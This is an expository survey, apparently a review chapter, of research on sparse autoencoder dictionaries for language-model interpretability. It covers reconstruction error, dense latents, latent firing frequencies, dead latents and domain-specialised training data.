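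The four-feature example from earlier shows why this can work. If the dictionary misses the feature of strength 1, the squared error is 1 when that feature is present and 0 otherwise. The dot product of the activation with the missing direction has exactly the same values. More generally, if features are perpendicular and feature $i$ always has strength $s_i$ when it is active, the direction $a = \sum_i s_i d_i$ over the missing features gives

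$$a^\top x = \sum_{\text{missing and active}} s_i^2 = \lVert e(x) \rVert_2^2 .$$

Real features vary in strength and overlap, so the match is only approximate.

A predictable error size doesn't prove that features are missing, however. Suppose a dictionary misses no features, but each active latent adds an independent error with squared length $c_i$. The total squared error is then roughly the sum of $c_i$ over the active latents, and the direction $\sum_i (c_i/s_i)\, d_i$ predicts it equally well.

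Predicting the whole error vector is more demanding. It takes a matrix $B$:

$$B^* = \arg\min_B\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bx - e(x) \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $R^2$ ranges from 0.15 to 0.72 across dictionaries, and it falls as the dictionary gets wider and as more latents are active. $B^*x$ can be thought of as the part of the error that an ordinary linear layer running alongside the dictionary could recover. A sparse dictionary cannot reproduce such a layer, which uses every direction at once. Engels and colleagues infer that dictionaries mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

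They also compared small dictionaries with larger ones on the same tokens, using a single number $c$:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c\; \mathbb{E}\left(c\,\lVert e_{\text{small}}(x) \rVert_2^2 - \lVert e_{\text{large}}(x) \rVert_2^2\right)^2 .$$

For dictionaries with about 60 active latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a smaller dictionary's error on a token predicts a larger dictionary's error on it well. The prediction weakens as the difference in width grows but remains good overall. Large and small dictionaries thus mostly have high error on the same tokens.

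A uniform reduction in error across tokens fits better with errors that contain many small contributions on every token. If a wider dictionary improved mainly by picking up a few strong, rare features, its error would fall sharply on the tokens where they occur and stay the same elsewhere, and a single multiplier would describe the change poorly. The small contributions could still come from individually rare features, if each token involves many of them and the larger dictionary finds a similar share on every token.

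### Linear and nonlinear error

The regression on the error vector divides the error into two parts. Engels and colleagues call $B^*x$ the linear error and the remainder, $e(x) - B^*x$, the nonlinear error. The nonlinear share of the variance is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\left(x,\; \hat{x} + B^*x\right),$$

which is what remains unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the dictionary's reconstruction. If a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the regression predicts half of that, the linear and nonlinear errors are about 10% each.

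At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear share stays roughly constant as dictionaries widen, provided that the number of active latents stays the same. The total error falls with width, but the regression also predicts a smaller fraction of it, so the reduction is in the linear error. For individual tokens, too, the length of the linear error falls with width, while the length of the nonlinear error mostly does not. Allowing more active latents does reduce the nonlinear share.

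If the nonlinear error stays constant as dictionaries get wider, the total error cannot fall below it. Engels and colleagues drew a horizontal line through the nonlinear error of the layer-20 dictionaries with about 60 active latents. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4. The fitted constant was above the horizontal line. If these fits are right, the unexplained variance consists of a portion that wider dictionaries will remove, a linear portion that they will not, and the nonlinear error.

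The permanent linear portion is the least certain of these, because it is estimated as the gap between a flat line and a fitted constant. As the GPT-4 measurements showed, a slow power law with no constant can look almost identical to one with a constant over the widths people can test. If the total error at layer 20 keeps falling slowly, this portion consists of features that a much wider dictionary would find.

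### A model of the error

Engels and colleagues explain these results with a model in which only some of what a language model represents consists of sparse directions. An activation is a sum of $n$ features plus a dense component:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x).$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its strength, which is zero on most tokens. $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ stands for anything that does not fit into a few dimensions, such as random noise or some nonlinear features. They assume that a dictionary learns the $m$ most common features, though imperfectly, with directions $\hat{y}_i$ and strengths $\hat{w}_i$. Subtracting its reconstruction from $x$ gives

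$$e(x) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced by the dictionary}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i\, y_i}_{\text{features not yet learned}} .$$

To connect these terms with the linear and nonlinear error, they assume that no linear function of the activation predicts the introduced error, which is plausible because the dictionary is nonlinear. If the dense component and the missing features also occupy a subspace perpendicular to the learned features, the best matrix $B$ is a projection onto that subspace, and it recovers both exactly from the activation. The linear error then consists of the dense component and the missing features, and the nonlinear error is the introduced error.

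The dense component therefore counts as linear error even if it is pure noise. The regression's input is the activation, which already contains the noise, so a matrix can pass the noise through to the prediction.

The model explains the main pattern. A wider dictionary raises $m$, which moves features out of the last term and shrinks the linear error. If the dense and introduced terms stay about the same, the nonlinear error stays flat and the total error approaches a floor. Engels and colleagues also added known amounts of noise to artificial activations and found that the procedure could mostly separate the dense and introduced parts.

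### Tests of the split

If the nonlinear error consists of the dictionary's own mistakes and the linear error largely of undiscovered features, the two should behave differently. Engels and colleagues first tested this with the error-size regression, which works well for a sum of nearly perpendicular sparse features. The regression predicts an activation's squared length almost perfectly from the activation, but it predicts the squared length of the nonlinear error notably less well than that of the linear error.

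They then trained separate dictionaries on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, using roughly 100 million tokens. The errors came from a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 16,000 latents and 60 active per token, for which the two parts are about equal in size. The dictionary trained on the linear error left about 54% of that error's variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left about 59%.

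The latents trained on the linear error were also easier to explain. Llama 3.1 70B read examples on which a latent fired, wrote a description, and predicted from the description alone whether the latent would fire on other text. Averaged over 1,000 random latents from each dictionary, the linear-error latents scored about 5 percentage points higher.

These differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small. A dictionary that misses more than half of the linear error has not found a neat collection of overlooked features in it. The comparison also favours the linear error for a reason that has nothing to do with missing features. Since $B^*x$ is a matrix times the activation, any sparse structure in the activation carries over to it:

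$$B^*x = \sum_i w_i\, (B^* y_i) + B^*\,\mathrm{Dense}(x).$$

The learned features can appear in this sum along with the missing ones, with the same strengths but different directions. The linear error could therefore look sparse and fairly interpretable even if it contained nothing new. The same argument applies to predicting its length.

Putting either part of the reconstruction error back into the activation recovers the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

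Engels and colleagues also tried to shrink the nonlinear error directly. If the error arises because the encoder picks the wrong latents or the wrong values for them, a better search over the same dictionary should reduce it. They kept the decoder directions fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, using the same number of active latents per token. Gradient pursuit is a greedy algorithm that adds one latent at a time, choosing each to match the part of the activation still unexplained. Researchers call this inference-time optimisation because it happens when the dictionary is used, not during training.

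The greedy search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part stayed almost the same. Engels and colleagues suspect that the search mostly fixed easy linear errors such as shrinkage. Encoder mistakes that a greedy search can correct therefore seem to be a small share of the nonlinear error. But a greedy search may not find the best combination of latents, and this one had to use directions that were trained to work with the original encoder.

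They had more success predicting the error from other dictionaries. The residual stream after a layer is the sum of the residual stream before it and the outputs of the layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. Each piece has its own Gemma Scope dictionary, so they regressed the layer-20 error on the reconstructions of the earlier pieces. The reconstructions predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and up to about 10% of the total error. That could help researchers who trace computations through a model and currently have to treat the whole error as unexplained.

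The layer-20 reconstruction $\hat{x}$ predicts 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is less informative than it looks because the nonlinear error, $x - \hat{x} - B^*x$, contains $\hat{x}$ by definition.

### Does "linearly predictable" mean "not yet learned"?

Shrinkage may explain some of the linear error but not most of it. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If the regression only corrected for this, the error would be a scaled-down copy of the activation, and the linear prediction would point in the same direction as $x$, with a cosine near 1. Engels and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.5, so only about a quarter of the prediction's squared length lies along the activation.

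A harder problem is that the missing features need not have a subspace to themselves. Under superposition, learned and missing features have to share directions to some extent. Consider the extreme case where both kinds spread evenly over all dimensions and vary independently. Suppose the missing features hold a share $\mu$ of the total variance and the dictionary makes no mistakes on the rest. The best linear guess at the missing part is then simply $\mu x$. It predicts a fraction $\mu$ of the error's variance, and what is left over is

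$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \mu\,(1-\mu).$$

With $\mu = 0.2$, the regression has an $R^2$ of only 0.2 and assigns 16% of the total variance to nonlinear error, although the dictionary introduced no error. Engels and colleagues recognise this general problem, and treat the part that the regression fails to predict as an upper bound on the error that the dictionary introduces.

Real activations are not fully mixed. For the dictionary with 16,000 latents, the regression predicts about half of the error. If the activations were fully mixed, the dictionary would have to miss half of all the variance, which is more than any of the errors listed above for GPT-4. The nonlinear error would also fall with width. If a wider dictionary cut $\mu$ from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, the nonlinear error would drop from 16% to 9% of the variance. The flat line at the middle layers is therefore evidence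 against missing features as the main source of the nonlinear error there.

It is unclear how general the flat line is. Engels and colleagues also looked at layers 5 and 19 of the 2B model and layers 9 and 31 of the 9B model, where the nonlinear share fell somewhat as the dictionaries widened. They consider this decline uncertain because Gemma Scope has few dictionaries at those layers. The direct evidence for a floor of nonlinear error thus comes from one layer in each of two related models.

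The limit on active latents could also produce a flat line, even if no features are missing and the encoder is well trained. Suppose a feature is present on 10% of tokens, with a strength between 0 and 1 on those tokens, and a JumpReLU dictionary has a perfect latent for it with a threshold of 0.3. The dictionary drops the feature whenever its strength is below 0.3, so the error contains those small values. The best linear function of the feature's strength predicts less than 2% of the variance of this error, because the error rises with strength up to the threshold and is zero above it. Nearly all of the error therefore counts as nonlinear.

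A lower threshold would reduce this kind of error, but more latents would not. This matches the finding that, at the middle layers, the nonlinear share depends on the number of active latents and hardly on width. It would also explain why gradient pursuit made so little difference, since it had to use the same number of latents. The error model counts these dropped values in the introduced term, but the sparsity that makes the dictionary useful is what causes them.

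Changing the training data gives better evidence that some of the linear error consists of unlearned features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU dictionaries only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens, at layer 20 of the two Gemma 2 models. Medical terms that are rare in general text are common in this data, so a dictionary of the same width is more likely to learn latents for them. The medical dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries, and they contained latents for specific topics such as infectious mononucleosis.

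O'Neill and colleagues then repeated the regressions on the 9B model. Both the size of the error and the error vector were less predictable from the activation with the specialised dictionaries than with Gemma Scope. The error model predicts this if the specialised dictionaries had learned features that would otherwise be part of the linear error.

However, $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}$ was higher for the medical dictionaries, which means that the nonlinear error took up more of the activation's variance, although O'Neill and colleagues describe it as smaller. The increase suggests that this error depends partly on the dictionary and its training. If it depended only on the language model and the number of active latents, specialising the dictionary should not have changed it. The medical dictionaries were trained on only 49 million tokens. The largest has about a million latents, so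 it saw fewer than 50 tokens per latent, compared with about 2,400 for the largest GPT-4 dictionary. Short training may have left the medical dictionaries less accurate on the features they do have.

### Signals that are active on many tokens

The dense component in the error model could be noise, but some dense structure is useful to the language model. Dictionaries usually learn some latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, and researchers were unsure whether these latents were a side effect of training.

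Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents, those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, reflect something in the activations. They trained a dictionary on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new dictionary on the remainder. The new dictionary had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new dictionary learned dense latents again. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, so dense latents do reflect something in the activations.

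Many of these latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line.

Sun and colleagues identified what some dense latents do. In early layers, many track how far the token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. At the last layer, about a fifth of the dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. Another 40% at that layer lie partly in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing the information along some of these directions changed the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the model's predictions much more than doing the same for random latents. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the model's final rescaling step, so the model seems to use these signals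 to adjust its confidence.

They explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

These latents are part of the reconstruction, so the variance they capture is not in the error. But they show that activations contain signals that are not sparse. Twenty signals that are each present on half of all tokens take up ten active latents per token on average, out of perhaps 60. Because the number of active latents is limited, weaker signals of the same kind would be left out in favor of stronger features and end up in the error, however wide the dictionary was.

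Engels and colleagues propose giving dictionaries a small dense channel for such signals. The bypass method described earlier uses the smallest such channel, a single direction. It made a large difference only in Qwen-2.5-7B, so one direction is not enough in most models.

### Features with more than one dimension

A dictionary also assumes that each feature is a single direction. Engels and colleagues cite work that found circular features in the language models Mistral and Llama, and other work on small recurrent networks whose features do not fit in any linear subspace. A position on a circle needs two coordinates, so a dictionary must either activate two latents for it, which leaves fewer for other features, or cover the circle with many latents, each standing for a short arc, which makes the reconstruction slightly wrong for most positions. None of these studies measured how much of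 the error comes from such features.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, replaced the dictionary with a different kind of description. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the activation space into regions. Each region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and its own small set of directions $W_k$, ten in their main experiments, and describes an activation as

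$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z_k ,$$

where $z_k$ holds the activation's ten coordinates within the region. An activation near the border between regions is a weighted average of several such descriptions. One region might cover film genres, for example, with directions that separate fantasy from detective stories.

They trained these models on 100 million activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared their mean squared error with that of public sparse autoencoders. They also compared them with K-means, which replaces each activation with the nearest of a fixed set of centres. Both the mixture and K-means had about 32,000 regions:

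| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | Regions with local directions | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the sparse autoencoders reconstruct better in every setting, but their results show this at only two of the four layers. The result for layer 8 of Llama is strange because even K-means with 1,000 centres (0.007) beats the sparse autoencoder. A few extreme activations or a difference in scaling may have inflated the sparse autoencoder's error there. The two methods are fairly close at the other three layers, and the sparse autoencoder is clearly better only at layer 6 of Gemma.

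With 32,000 regions, the mixture stores about 350,000 vectors, over five times as many as the 65,000 latents of the Gemma dictionaries, but it describes a typical activation with the choice of a region and ten coordinates, which is fewer numbers than most dictionaries use. Its error is still close to theirs, which suggests that much of the variation in activations is local, in directions that matter in one region and not in others. The experiment compares only total errors, so it does not show whether the regions capture the variance that sparse autoencoders miss.

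### The limits of a one-step encoder

Gradient pursuit gave only a small improvement, but it used a dictionary trained with an ordinary encoder. An ordinary encoder computes every latent's score in one step, without knowing which other latents will be active. Suppose an activation is $4d_1 + d_4$, with perpendicular directions, and the dictionary also has a near-duplicate latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.9 with $d_1$. If the encoder measures the activation along the decoder's directions, the scores are 4 for $d_1$, 3.6 for the near-duplicate and 1 for $d_4$. With a budget of two, TopK chooses the first two and misses $d_4$. A method that subtracts $4d_1$ before choosing again would find it. Training can reduce the problem by giving the encoder different directions from the decoder, but the overlap among thousands of latents limits how much this helps.

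Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, built an encoder that repeats the choice five times:

$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}\left(S z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\right), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0 .$$

$S$ is a learned matrix that lets each latent's previous value change the scores of the others. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ scores furthest from zero, so latents can be negative. The encoder and the dictionary were trained together, so the dictionary could adapt.

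On synthetic data made of exact sparse sums of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step encoder cut the error from 0.318 to 0.001, so the one-step encoder had caused almost all of the error. On activations from Pythia-160M, which also have 768 dimensions, the same change cut the error only from 0.179 to 0.148, using 4,096 latents with 40 active. An ordinary TopK dictionary of the same size reached 0.166, so the five-step encoder's error was about 11% lower.

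Encoder limits therefore explain part of the error in real activations, and probably more than the gradient pursuit result suggested. But if these activations were sums of 40 directions from a list of 4,096, like the synthetic ones, the five-step encoder should have removed nearly all of the error. Most of it remained, so the activations must contain more features than the dictionary has room for, more active features per token than its sparsity limit allows, or structure that is not a sparse sum.

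## How often learned features fire, and which ones are never found

A dictionary with fewer latents than the model has features must leave some out, and which ones depends largely on how often they occur. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with about 12 million working latents had roughly a 50% chance of containing a latent for a concept that occurred once in 12 million tokens. It lacked latents for most rarer concepts, including some that the model could discuss. When learned latents are ranked by how often they fire, their firing rates are roughly inversely proportional to their rank. These rates only imperfectly reflect how often the model's own features occur.

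### Frequency by rank

The measurements in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* come from three TopK dictionaries for the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. They have about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, with 64, 128 and 256 active per token. The researchers counted how often each latent fired on 100,000 held-out tokens and sorted the latents from most to least frequent. If frequency $f$ is a power of rank $r$, then

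$$f(r) = C\,r^{-\alpha} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log f(r) = \log C - \alpha \log r ,$$

so a plot of log frequency against log rank is a straight line, and linear regression gives its slope.

The slopes were between $-1.00$ and $-1.20$, with an $R^2$ of about 0.87 to 0.89. The researchers did the same for each latent's mean squared activation, which reflects how strongly it fires as well as how often. Those slopes were between $-1.03$ and $-1.27$, with an $R^2$ of 0.74 to 0.86. Both curves follow their fitted lines only through the middle of the ranking and fall faster at the rare end.

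The $R^2$ values are weaker evidence for a power law than they look. Features are ranked by frequency, so frequency must fall with rank, and a straight line on logarithmic axes fits many falling curves fairly well. If frequency fell exponentially with rank, the same regression would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.75.

An inverse law also has to fail for the most frequent latents. The firing frequencies add up to the number of latents active per token, which is 64 in the smallest dictionary. If frequency were exactly inversely proportional to rank across all 16,384 ranks, the top latent would fire about six times per token, but it can fire at most once.

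The bend at the rare end is harder to interpret. Under an inverse law, the rarest of 16,384 latents would still fire about 40 times in 100,000 tokens, so ordinary counting noise would not produce a steep drop. Sampling tokens in whole passages could. If each passage has 512 tokens, the sample contains only about 200 passages, and a latent for chess openings might not fire in any of them. Repeating the count on 100 times as many tokens would show whether the bend moves.

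Poorly trained latents could also cause the bend. The researchers trained the dictionaries on 50 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once per million tokens appeared only about 50 times. Many latents may never have converged on a rare feature.

The fixed number of active latents can also make weak features look rarer than they are. If a weak feature is present on 1% of tokens but is among the 64 strongest on only a tenth of those, its latent fires on 0.1% of tokens.

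Similar curves appear outside language. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026), a paper on image search, reports power-law fits to how often a vision model's latents fire in seven image collections, with exponents from 1.20 to 2.32 and an $R^2$ of 0.92 to 0.97. It counts images rather than tokens in which a latent fires, so its exponents are not directly comparable with those for Gemma. A larger exponent means that rare latents account for a smaller share of all firings.

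### Latents that almost never fire

In some early dictionaries, most of the latents that fired rarely were uninterpretable. Bricken and colleagues plotted how often latents fired in each dictionary they trained on a one-layer transformer, and many of the histograms had two peaks. In one dictionary, the peaks were near one token in 10 million and one in 100,000. Almost all the latents around the more frequent peak were interpretable, but almost none around the rarer peak were. In very wide dictionaries, most latents belonged to the rarer cluster.

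Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work, found that the latents in this cluster had nearly identical encoder directions, while their decoder directions looked random. On one input, 95% of them fired. Latents for many different rare features would not share an encoder direction or fire together this way.

Templeton, Batson and Henighan offered an explanation in Anthropic's February 2024 *Circuits Updates*. On their account, these latents never learned a useful direction. When such a latent fires, it adds to the error and to the L1 penalty, so training pushes its score down. Training can do this by lowering the latent's bias or by changing its encoder weights. The encoder receives each activation minus a constant vector, so a neuron that is almost always near zero becomes a nearly constant negative input, such as $-0.2$. A positive weight on that neuron lowers the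 score on almost every token, just as a more negative bias would. All the failed latents end up using the same weakly active neurons, which is why their encoders point the same way.

Bricken and colleagues had also noticed that more of these latents died with longer training. That fits the explanation, because a latent's weights change mainly when it fires. A dying latent therefore fades more and more slowly, and many are still fading when training stops.

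A rare latent is evidence of a rare feature only if someone has checked what it responds to. But the interpretable ones do point to real rare features. Bricken and colleagues found more of them, and rarer ones, each time they widened the dictionary, and concluded that they had not found all the features of even a one-layer model.

### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues chose concepts first and then looked for their latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a prompt containing the concept and took the five latents with the largest activations on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. For Richard Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" was not specific enough, while "especially Richard Feynman" barely qualified.

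"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. It used concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings, and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Elements that appear frequently in that text almost always had a latent, and those that appear rarely or never did not. The other three categories showed a similar pattern.

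The chance of finding a latent rises along an S-shaped curve as the concept becomes more common. It reaches 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of working latents, which gives these approximate thresholds:

| Latents in the dictionary | Working latents | Concept frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | Slightly below 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
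| 4 million | 2.7 million | Slightly below 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | Slightly below 1 in 12 million tokens |

When Templeton and colleagues multiplied the frequencies by the number of working latents, the three curves nearly coincided. They speculate that Zipf's law is the reason. If the feature of rank $r$ has frequency $C/r$ and a dictionary contains the $N$ most common features, the rarest feature in it has frequency $C/N$, so the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of working latents. By extrapolation, finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working latents.

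The test is imperfect. Its search for "lead" also finds the verb, and it doesn't count a latent for the concept that is only the sixth most active. A more important problem is that the dictionaries' training data closely resembled Sonnet's own, so a rare element could be missing either because the dictionary was trained on too few examples of it or because Sonnet never formed a feature for it.

### Knowledge without a dedicated feature

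Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn used a similar gap to estimate how many features the model has. The dictionary has latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude can answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets cross. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. If each of these has its own feature, the model would have at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary found, or more than a billion.

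They add that models may have "memorization features", each helping to recall one particular passage, and that these could be numerous and very rare. They write that finding features below some frequency may be practically impossible unless dictionary learning becomes orders of magnitude more efficient.

The estimate depends on assuming that if the model knows about this shop, the shop has its own feature. But Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can specify one thing by combining several features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A thousand features taken three at a time give about 166 million combinations. The coffee shop could be a combination of "café", "Mission District" and a feature for an unusual word in its name.

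A model can also store knowledge in its weights without representing it as a separate direction at the layer under study. To name a street that crosses another, for example, the model needs weights that map one street name to the other. But the dictionary covers only the middle layer, where the activation might represent just the street's name and the fact that the question is about San Francisco.

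The coverage results do not settle this, because a dictionary can learn a latent for a combination of features. Suppose the model represents a famous bridge as the sum of three features that often occur together. A single latent pointing along that sum can replace three active latents every time the bridge appears, so training favours it if the bridge is common enough. A latent for the bridge therefore does not show that the model has a separate feature for it, and a dictionary with no latent for a small café has not necessarily missed a feature, since the model may represent the café as a combination too.

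A more direct test would replace the activation on the café's name with the dictionary's reconstruction of it and ask the model about the café. If the model still answered correctly, the latents already in the dictionary would be enough. Olah and Jermyn's note reports no such test, so the figure of 100 times as many features is best treated as a reasonable guess. Many rare features quite likely exist, because each wider dictionary has found more, but it is much less clear that there is one for every fact.

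### Too few examples

A rare feature is hard to learn because the training data contains few examples of it. If tokens were independent, a latent that fires with probability $p$ on each token would fire on none of $T$ tokens with probability about $e^{-pT}$. The table applies this formula to the 10-million-token test for dead latents and to a 40-billion-token training run, like the one for Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary.

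| Feature occurs once in | Occurrences in 40 billion tokens | Chance that a perfect latent looks dead in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 40,000 | Under 0.01% |
| 10 million tokens | 4,000 | 37% |
| 100 million tokens | 400 | 90% |
| 1 billion tokens | 40 | 99% |

The test therefore cannot tell a working latent from a dead one if the feature is rare enough. In Sonnet's largest dictionary, a latent that fired once per mention of a concept at the 50% threshold would have a more than 40% chance of being counted as dead. Some of the latents counted as dead, which made up 65% of the dictionary, may have been working, although a latent that fires on several tokens around each mention would be easier to detect.

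The extra loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents can harm working ones for the same reason. A good latent for a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would look dead most of the time, and the extra loss could train it towards something else before its feature appeared again. With the 8,192-token batches that Bricken and colleagues used, about 12,000 updates would pass between occurrences.

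Templeton and colleagues assume that a feature must appear in the training data some fixed number of times before a dictionary learns it. Finding features ten times rarer then takes ten times as much data, as well as ten times as many latents. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth, about $n^{0.65}$ tokens for $n$ latents, but they measured only how long the reconstruction error keeps improving, and rare features have very little effect on that error.

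### Better data for rare features

Collecting examples of a rare feature takes fewer tokens if the training text comes from a domain where the feature is more common. If a disease is mentioned once per 100 million tokens of general text, and only in the 1% of that text that is medical, then it is mentioned once per million tokens of medical text. Fifty million tokens of medical text would contain about 50 mentions, as many as five billion tokens of general text.

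The medical dictionaries that O'Neill and colleagues trained gained specific latents in this way, including one for fractures of the femur. The Gemma Scope latents they list for comparison on medical text include ones for "often", "a" and "an". They also cite Kissane and others, who found features for refusing requests in dictionaries trained on chat data but not in those trained on pretraining text.

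O'Neill and colleagues changed only the dictionary, not the language model, so their result helps resolve the ambiguity in the Sonnet test. At least some concepts are missing from the dictionary because of how it was trained, even though the model represents them.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) specialise a general dictionary by training it further on text from one domain. For physics, they searched a large web dataset for text similar to 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They then trained a 16,384-latent dictionary for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. At the same number of active latents, splicing in this dictionary harmed the model's predictions on physics text less than splicing in one trained further on the whole web dataset.

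To test whether the specialised dictionary covered rarer concepts, the researchers listed the ten tokens that each latent promotes most strongly in the model's output, then calculated what share of the tokens in physics papers appeared in at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered a significantly higher share of the rare tokens, many of which were physics terms. This is indirect evidence, since a latent can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

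They also tested whether the latents were useful. They trained a classifier to identify professions from biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, so that it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for that reliance. With the specialised dictionaries, accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst rose by 12.5%. Specialising the dictionaries took only five example biographies and 8 million retrieved tokens.

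Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss so that badly reconstructed tokens count for more. If $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$ of $N$, their loss is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right).$$

For two tokens with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. The tilted loss is about 2.4 at $t = 1$ and 2.9 at $t = 10$, so a large $t$ concentrates training on the token with the highest loss. Training this way reportedly made latents easier to interpret and improved concept detection, while degrading the model's predictions about as much as training on the average loss did. A possible drawback is that a token can have a high loss because of noise or dense structure, which a new latent for a rare concept would not fix.

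More data of the ordinary kind also helps, but reconstruction scores do not show it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for three language models on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. In most cases the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions nearly as well with 25 million tokens as with 500 million. Ghosh and colleagues then paired the latents of the small-data and full-data dictionaries one to one. They counted a latent as recovered if matching by encoder and matching by decoder chose the same partner and both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

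| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK | Recovered, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures do not show how much of the gap is due to data. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's finding that dictionaries trained on identical data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features. The table may overstate the agreement, because both runs may have begun from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matching latents have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise.

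Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing diverse data by repeatedly picking the activation furthest from those already chosen. A language model could describe the resulting latents more accurately than those from random data in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions preserved the original model's predictions less well. At 5 million tokens, the chosen activations were also 29% longer on average than random ones, so the method may favour unusually strong activations more than rare concepts.

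### From latent frequencies to feature frequencies

Even an exact count of how often latents fire would not measure how often the model's features occur, partly because of splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Templeton and colleagues found that a San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary became two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. If the eleven shared the original's firings equally, each would fire one-eleventh as often, even though the model was the same.

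*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) works out how far splitting could go. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and devoting $n_i$ latents to it leaves an error proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. A circular feature could behave like this, since more latents mean shorter arcs. Minimising the total error $\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta}$ for a fixed number of latents gives

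$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} .$$

Common features therefore get more latents than rare ones. If $\beta < \alpha$, the number of distinct features in a dictionary of width $N$ grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds about six times as many features, and the other new latents go to features the narrower dictionary had already found.

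Splitting on this scale probably affects only some features. If a feature's latents take turns firing, each fires with frequency $p_i/n_i \propto p_i^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta = 0.2$, two features whose frequencies differ by a factor of 1,000 would have latents whose frequencies differ by a factor of only about 3, but the latents in the Gemma dictionaries fire at far more unequal rates.

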